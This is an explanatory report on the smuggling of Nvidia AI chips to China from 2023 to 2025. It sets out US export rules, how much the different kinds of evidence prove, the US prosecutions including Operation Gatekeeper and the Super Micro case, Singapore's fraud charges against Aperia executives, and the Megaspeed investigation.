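# Nvidia GPU smuggling to China, 2023 to 2025: prosecutions and documented cases

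## What the export rules forbid and what counts as proof of smuggling

GPU smuggling to China is the shipment of advanced AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, to Chinese buyers without the export licence that US law requires. The United States introduced the licence requirement in October 2022 and has changed it several times since. American prosecutors have brought several criminal cases, Singapore has charged three men with fraud, and journalists have described shipments that no court has examined. To learn from these sources which routes the chips took or how often smugglers were caught, readers need to know what was illegal at the time and how far to trust each kind of report.

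### The chips and the servers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits the arithmetic behind AI models. The relevant GPUs here are data-centre models, such as Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro build them into AI servers, computers that usually hold eight GPUs each, and most smuggled GPUs are moved inside these servers. When a court document gives only the number of servers, the number of GPUs is therefore about eight times higher. Some newer systems are larger. In its annual report, Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled design, launched in 2024, that joins 72 GPUs of its Blackwell generation.

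Chinese companies have three reasons to pay smugglers for Nvidia's restricted chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The chips outperform what Chinese labs can buy legally, exist in larger numbers, and have more mature software. The software is the hardest to give up, since a lab that has written its code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has to rework the code as well as replace the hardware. Of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 whose training hardware is known, CNAS found two that used Chinese chips.

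One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. CNAS put the likely profit from three such reported cases at about $140 million, compared with a US budget of about $55 million a year for enforcing all export controls. The profit figure rests on press reports, so it is only a rough guide to the incentive to smuggle.

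### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its first controls on AI chips for China, set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered both advanced chips and computers containing them, so a server needed a licence just as a bare chip did. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the controls applied to chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing power and another of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 and H100 reached both. Nvidia then made versions with slower links for the Chinese market, the A800 at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300, and sold them lawfully for about a year.

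In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. It kept "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. CSIS reports that BIS lowered the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to catch small but efficient designs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reproduced Nvidia's list of affected products, which included the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card.

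The 2023 rule also extended to 43 more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS feared that goods would pass through them to China. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list, which affects many of the later cases. Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that it applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

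In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an attempt at a worldwide system of export controls. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, in the newsletter scowcroft, describes three tiers of countries, with caps on chip imports for about 120 of them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so no smuggling case can be based on it.

Between those two dates, the government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia (2025) reported in its quarterly results that officials told it on 9 April 2025 that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The government granted some H20 licences in August, but Nvidia reported only about $60 million in sales under them in its annual report of February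 2026.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of the H200 and a rival AMD chip in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS put this into effect with a rule of 15 January 2026, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Sellers still needed a licence. Nvidia received one in February for small quantities, but had earned nothing from it when it published its annual report.

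The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most recently tightened the rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion (the sending of goods to a different country or user from the one declared). Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same document formally repealed the diffusion rule.

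These rules are not retroactive. Most buyers in Shanghai could legally import an H800 in June 2023, but sending one there without a licence in June 2024 was illegal. The H20's status changed in a single day. The timing matters most for shipments to Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, whose paperwork looked valid because neither destination required a licence at the time. Exporting a GPU to Malaysia in 2024 was generally legal if it stayed there, so prosecutors in such a case have to show that the exporter knew it would go on to China.

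Later permission does not excuse an earlier offence. Axios' *DOJ* reported that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about H100s and H200s, on the same day that Trump cleared H200 sales.

### Offences and enforcement

Prosecutors rely mainly on two federal crimes. Violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Commerce Department's licence rules, carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Smuggling goods out of the United States carries a maximum of 10. The Act requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and the smuggling statute requires proof that the defendant acted fraudulently or knowingly, so recovered messages and false labels are important evidence in these cases. A seller who believed a buyer's false end-user declaration, the statement of who will use the goods and where, has committed neither crime.

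The Act also lets the Commerce Department impose licence requirements on a named company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes this practice as fairly regular for chip exports to China. Outsiders may learn of such a letter only when the company tells its shareholders.

BIS agents investigate, often alongside the FBI, and customs officers can stop goods at the port. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. BIS on its own can fine companies, seize shipments and bar firms from trade. It can also send officials to do a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where the buyer promised they would be.

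BIS's enforcement staff is small. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the fiscal year, with 25 officials posted overseas. They cover every controlled American product, from aircraft parts to toxins. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said their caseload was more than they could handle and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. An agency seeking money has a reason to overstate its need, but the trend in funding partly supports his complaint. BIS as a whole had $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, and $235 million in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee, after asking for $303 million. It wants $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Senate's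 bill would give it $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 65 convictions, 232 seizures and 1,786 post-shipment verifications, and says that penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals cover all goods, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate for smuggled GPUs. The convictions it lists include cases involving guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela, and Cadence Design Systems received one of the largest penalties, $95 million, over chip-design software and hardware.

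### Lawful access to the same chips

A Chinese lab's possession of H100-class hardware does not prove smuggling. CSIS notes that Chinese firms stockpiled heavily before the controls tightened. Chips imported then are still legal to own. Other firms bought models that were permitted at the time: A800s and H800s until October 2023, H20s until April 2025, and small licensed quantities since.

Renting is the hardest case to classify. A Chinese company can train a model on GPUs in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing the Chinese border, and no rule specifically covered such access from 2023 to 2025. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),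 an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

In the new rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Until a court rules on them, it seems safest to leave remote access out of any count of smuggled chips, except where the recipient's ultimate parent was Chinese. In those cases a licence was already required, wherever the goods were going. A data centre in Singapore that secretly belonged to a Chinese company could therefore break the rules even if its servers never left Singapore.

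Press accounts often say that buying a restricted GPU inside China breaks no Chinese law. This is plausible but unconfirmed. American export rules are not Chinese law, and the trade is fairly open. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. But Beijing has separately restricted imports of the H200, according to Scowcroft. The American rules cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so they can still apply to a sale inside China.

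### How much each kind of evidence proves

A guilty plea or verdict is the strongest evidence available, because the defendant has admitted the facts in court or a jury has found them beyond reasonable doubt. But a plea establishes only what the defendant admitted. It may not separate completed exports from attempted ones, and it does not bind anyone else named in the same court papers.

Indictments and criminal complaints come next. They can include invoices, messages and serial numbers, and prosecutors expect to defend them at trial. But they need only meet the standard of probable cause, and the defence has not yet answered them. Charges can also weaken. In one of the five American cases that EconoTimes reviewed, the judge excluded key evidence. BIS's annual report describes the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever,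 but its account of the case is based on an indictment, not a verdict. Singapore's charges also belong at this level, though they allege fraud rather than a breach of export rules.

An administrative listing ranks below charges as proof. The main example is an addition to the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. BIS needs reasonable cause to list a company, not a trial, and it publishes a sentence or two of explanation. A listing ranks slightly above good journalism here because officials can draw on intelligence that reporters lack and because it has legal consequences. That ranking is arguable, since a newspaper that has obtained contracts or customs records, and describes them, gives readers more to check.

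Reports from unnamed sources are weaker evidence, especially in this trade, because the people willing to talk are often sellers, who gain from seeming well supplied. One Chinese start-up founder told reporters in 2024 that the country held more than 100,000 H100s. He may have been right, but he had no way to verify the total.

Statistical estimates are the weakest proof of any particular shipment, but they are the only evidence that covers the whole trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It ran a simulation many times, drawing the number of front companies and the size of their orders from plausible ranges, which it based on press reports of smuggling cases where possible. The estimate can therefore be no more reliable than those reports.

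## What American prosecutors have alleged and proved

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the Justice Department announced at least six criminal cases over restricted GPUs allegedly bound for China. The public record shows guilty pleas by two men and one company, and the rest remains allegation. The values in the table are not directly comparable because some count chips that reached China, while others include orders that no supplier filled.

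| Case | Goods and value | Alleged route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang (California) | GPUs, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Arrests in August 2025; no known plea or verdict |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Florida) | GPUs, about $3.9 million | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges in November 2025; no known outcome |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan (Texas) | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million including attempts | Singapore and Malaysia, later Canada | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
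| Zheng, Kelly and English (Georgia) | Servers, about $170 million on order, none delivered | Thailand | Charges in March 2026; no known outcome |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York) | Servers, $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Lui (California) | Servers, more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrest in October 2026 |

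Some of these entries may not reflect the latest court decisions. EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions on 1 December 2026 and mentioned "judgments" without saying which defendants they concerned.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas case is the best documented. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston suburbs, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million to pay for the chips was wired from China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called this the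 first conviction in an AI diversion case.

Hsu was a straw purchaser, someone who buys in his own name for a hidden buyer. His supplier was the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China, which traced the orders through his plea agreement and other court papers. In October 2024 he bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. If every board was full, Hsu paid about $22,500 per GPU, less than half the $50,000 that another smuggler reportedly charged for each H100 sold inside a server.

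In the second, larger deal, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 GPUs. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first instalment of 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February. According to court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", though agents may have discovered this only after opening it. Lenovo said Hsu had deceived it, and The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part.

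Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in New York, ran the relabelling there through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. Workers covered Nvidia's name and product codes with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against a third defendant, Benlin Yuan, also describes new labels on the outer boxes, listing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

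The customs paperwork matched the stickers. American exporters must file an electronic declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, including a classification code that helps show whether they need a licence. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared "adapter" goods bound for an air freight site near Toronto, left the code blank and stated that no licence was required. The supposed American exporter had an address in a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of it. A bill of lading from March named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" items. Fox dates the agents' search of these filings to May, the month they learned of the warehouse, so the false descriptions had apparently gone undetected for about two months.

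On 10 May a representative of the company running a New Jersey warehouse told agents that the warehouse held 14 pallets of the goods, with 26 more on the way. Fox does not explain what first led agents there. Two days later an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin watched two workers changing the labels. One told him that the new labels were for "export purposes" and that they probably should not discuss it further. Agents removed the goods the next day.

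The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen their chips. One offered him $1 million to return them, provided a team could inspect them first. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, and according to Fox he arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them his employees. They checked the boxes on 27 May while agents watched, and the $1 million arrived in a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents detained everything, including 91 H200 baseboards, enough for 728 GPUs, as well as A100 boards and servers. The government valued the goods at about $30.3 million. Someone in the owners' group chat told members to dissolve the group and "Delete everyone."

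Fox alleges that Yuan and his colleagues then worked on a false purchase history to persuade BIS to release the chips. One planning document described a Colorado company in the story as a shell that could not survive BIS scrutiny, and included a suggestion to build it a simple website. Meanwhile, Yuan's office was storing a separate batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. One of his employees was already helping investigators and sent them photographs. The batch left under the description "contactor controllers", first with papers for a German company and then with papers for Taiwan, before BIS stopped it in June.

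Yuan's messages may help his defense. He asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and urged a reply "based on the facts". He also refused to let his employee attach the fake labels, although the employee told agents that Yuan was worried the labels would look suspicious. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10.

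Hsu also faces up to 10 years in prison. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there appears to be no public report of the result. Many records in his case were unavailable on the courts' website when prosecutors announced his plea.

Much of the $160 million never reached China. Hsu paid $53 million for chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Fox puts the purchases at $60 million or more. Ganjei said that agents had kept roughly another $100 million from leaving, but most of that must be orders that Hsu never paid for, since seizures in the whole operation totaled a little over $50 million in goods and cash.

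Hsu was not the network's only source. Two bills of lading in the warehouse showed that goods had come from a retailer in Massachusetts. Fox dates the Hong Kong company's conspiracy to November 2023, 18 months before agents visited the warehouse, but gives no total for what the company shipped in that time.

### Shell companies in California and Florida

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. They founded the company shortly after the first chip controls took effect. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that they exported GPUs to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. Export records show at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

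Those forwarders never paid ALX. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. The payments are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's account of where the boxes went. Prosecutors also say that ALX falsely labelled a December 2024 shipment as goods that needed no special licence, and that messages on the defendants' phones discussed sending chips through Malaysia to evade American law. Agents seized the phones only days before the arrests, so the messages cannot have started the investigation, and the announcement doesn't explain what did.

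In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho of Tampa, Brian Curtis Raymond and two Chinese nationals, Li and Chen, with crimes including smuggling and money laundering. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a conspiracy to export Nvidia GPUs to China. The alleged buyer of record was Janford Realtor, a real estate agency that had never listed or sold a home, according to Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling*. The group allegedly moved nearly $3.9 million worth of technology through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025.

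Janford was an estate agency with no sales. A supplier that looked even briefly at its business would have had reason to ask why it needed data-centre chips.

### The order that suppliers stopped

Prosecutors in Atlanta brought a case in March 2026 in which suppliers did ask questions. The Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. He allegedly paid more than $20 million of that in January 2024.

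English then asked the supplier to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its compliance review. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip maker tried but failed to verify the Thai user, and the supplier put the order on hold and refunded the money, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The article identified the supplier as probably Super Micro and the chip maker as probably Nvidia. English tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company but failed.

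Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks working. The checks did stop the sale, but this was easier because English had introduced a man from a Chinese company.

In early 2024 BIS got a separate lead when an anonymous tipster emailed it screenshots of the group's correspondence. The arrests came two years later, after border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport in February 2026 and detained his phone. Messages on the phone included Zheng's instruction not to mention China and his assurance that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them. They also included a demand from English for a written promise that nothing illegal was going on. English's lawyers could use that demand to argue that he did not act wilfully, though another message, in which he admitted faking company details, would weaken that argument.

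### The Super Micro case

In the largest of the six cases, prosecutors in New York allege that people inside the supplier helped the buyer, which makes compliance checks much weaker. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

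The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records persuaded Super Micro's compliance staff that the Southeast Asian company was the real user.

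That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the announcement, at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The servers diverted in those few weeks were worth about ten times as much as what prosecutors think Hsu got into China in eight months.

Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide the servers' absence from anyone who came to count them. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun allegedly answered questions at the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

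It is unclear whether the dummies fooled the government inspectors. The episode does show a limit of post-shipment verification, since an official who counts boxes and reads serial numbers without switching the machines on could easily approve a warehouse full of replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment did not include the obstruction count. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court has set sentencing for 8 September 2027.

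Liaw resigned from Super Micro's board and has pleaded not guilty. His next listed court date is 3 May 2027. Sun's testimony could help prove that a conspiracy existed, but prosecutors would still have to show what Liaw knew. Chang is living in Taiwan, beyond the court's reach. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls.

### Who received the chips

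On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, names those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. In the Justice Department's announcement, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology, but he did not say which part of the government.

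In the other five cases, the chips can generally be traced only to an intermediary or an unnamed customer. Fox calls the Hong Kong logistics company in the Texas case the "ultimate customer" for some of the GPUs, but a logistics company is unlikely to use 728 H200s itself. The Wire China linked that company, Fortune Global, to Shengda, a Shenzhen business that provides logistics for data centres. Yuan's parent company counts Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance among its clients, but that does not connect any of them to the smuggled chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants discussed delivery locations in China, but their announcement does not name the locations or the buyers.

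Prosecutors have little need to go further, because an unlicensed export to China is illegal whoever ends up using the chips.

Officials have still focused on military uses in their public statements. Ganjei said that the chips in Hsu's case could help to design weapons, operate drones and analyse intelligence. But prosecutors did not say whether any foreign government was involved or what the buyers did with the chips, as KEDT noted.

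Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size could not supply the huge clusters that train leading AI models. He said the chips might instead go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia responded that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense to rely on American ones. Heim named no military buyer, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down the risk.

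## Singapore's fraud charges and the Megaspeed investigation

In three of the six American cases, prosecutors say chips passed through Singapore. Singapore can't charge anyone with breaking American export rules because its own law does not include them. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that the country would enforce export controls agreed by many countries but had no legal duty to enforce a single country's controls (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025). Singapore's prosecutors have relied on a fraud law instead.

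### Why the charge is fraud

Section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to make a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly". Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023), a law firm's briefing, explains that the section was meant for schemes in which a particular victim was hard to identify, such as the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The older offence of cheating requires proof that the lie led someone to act in a way that caused or was likely to cause harm, according to Rahmat Lim's *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act*. Section 424B has no such requirement, and the lie does not have to be material.

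In a server case, prosecutors therefore have to prove that the accused fraudulently or dishonestly made a false statement about who would use the servers. They don't have to prove that Dell or Super Micro believed it, or that any chips reached China, because the offence is complete once the buyer has lied. Evidence of where the servers went would still help, since finding them elsewhere is the simplest way to disprove a promise to keep them, but a resale to another company in Singapore could disprove it as well as a shipment to China.

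However, a conviction would prove only that someone lied, not that anything was exported to China. The section also took effect only on 28 July 2023, so it doesn't cover statements made in roughly the first nine months of the American controls.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, took a similar approach in August 2026. They indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers, 74 of which reached China before customs officers intercepted the rest, according to Gerut (2026) in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*. Former employees of Super Micro and Nvidia in Taiwan face charges of forgery and breach of trust.

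### The charges

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam said that no foreign government had supplied the tip or asked Singapore to act (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Officers carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with one count of fraud each. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were executives of Aperia, a Singapore technology group with a cloud business. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

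Prosecutors filed a second round of charges on 6 March. Wei and Woon had allegedly assured Dell and Super Micro in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised users. Prosecutors accused Li of lying to Super Micro in 2023, and now also of gaining access to a bank account to move money for his company. Li's lawyer objected to keeping him in custody, arguing that the remaining inquiries did not involve his client. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, and the judge kept him in custody, Chua reported.

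On 13 March prosecutors put the value of the alleged offences at more than US$390 million. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025), a note by the law firm Taxise Asia, attributes US$250 million of that to Woon and Wei. That leaves about US$140 million, presumably for the alleged scheme involving Li. These figures are the value of the alleged frauds, not estimates of what reached China.

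Prosecutors brought the next charge more than a year later, on 2 April 2026, against Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, and greatly widened the case in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy by Wei, Lim and Woon that ran from November 2023 to February 2025 and also deceived a third supplier, Asus. The three allegedly told suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would be the end-user. If the dates are right, they were still doing so in the month of the raids.

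Prosecutors also changed their account of Li's lie. In March 2025 they said he had told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. In July 2026 they said he had claimed that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was merely its employee.

| Accused | Role | Charges by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
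| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offences, including fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi; chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of acquiring the benefits of crime |
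| Three Aperia companies | Buyers of the servers | 8 of fraud in total |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of the servers | 2 of fraud |

According to the laundering charges, Wei put about S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. He bought it between July and October 2024, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). Police have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The US$250 million figure that prosecutors gave in 2025 may not cover all the purchases in the later charges, so comparing it with the alleged proceeds would not give a reliable profit margin.

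In November 2026 prosecutors moved on to Aperia's alleged customers. They brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, one for each transaction in which Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired servers from Aperia International, 917 servers in all. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). That article dates the charges to 13 November, while Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) gives 12 November. Prosecutors also took Superphi and NJ Global Financial to court, which brought the number of defendants to five people and six companies.

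These charges matter for the earlier ones too. If Aperia promised to use the servers itself and then passed 917 of them to two other companies, prosecutors may be able to prove the promise was false without tracing any servers abroad.

The 917 servers are also the best public indication of the case's size. With eight GPUs in each, they would hold about 7,300. Officials have not said whether these servers are the goods involved in the US$250 million of alleged fraud. If they are, each server cost about US$273,000, which is plausible for servers with restricted chips and a little more than the average price in the Georgia order that suppliers stopped.

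Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest all their charges. Their lawyers said the deals involved suppliers and customers in several countries with different rules, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. American export rules changed repeatedly in this period, but Wei's charges concern what he told suppliers, and a rule change would not make a false promise about the end-user true. The argument could help him more in disputing that he was dishonest, if he can show that he misunderstood what he was promising.

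The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the companies on 14 August 2026. No later hearing date, trial date, plea or verdict appears to be public.

### Malaysia and the link to DeepSeek

At his press conference in March 2025, Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. Officials did not know whether they had stayed there. Shanmugam said there was "some basis" for assuming that they had moved on, but declined to speculate about where. He said his officials "assessed" that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

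Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for records. In later statements, it did not disclose Malaysia's reply or mention any Malaysian arrests or charges. Shanmugam had warned that Singapore had "no visibility" beyond its borders, and 20 months later his ministry still had not named a destination beyond Malaysia.

Press coverage has often connected the case with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap AI assistant caused American technology stocks to fall in January 2025. Tan writes that the case came to light after a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through countries including Singapore. Shanmugam said instead that his officers had acted on the anonymous tip. When a reporter asked him whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he answered only that the servers had gone to Malaysia.

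The police summary of the July 2026 charges mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and reports of Shi's charges mention DeepSeek only as background. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The charges are not evidence of a connection to DeepSeek, but none of this rules one out, since prosecutors using section 424B do not need to name a final customer.

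American suspicion of Singapore also grew because buyers there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the Singapore billings were for goods that never entered the country. The 22% figure is therefore a poor measure of smuggling. Tan's answer is less relevant to the Aperia case, because servers built and shipped by Dell or Super Micro may not count as Nvidia's own deliveries.

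### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. The US and Singaporean governments have both investigated it, but neither had announced charges against it by late November 2026.

The US Commerce Department was the first to investigate Megaspeed, in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026).

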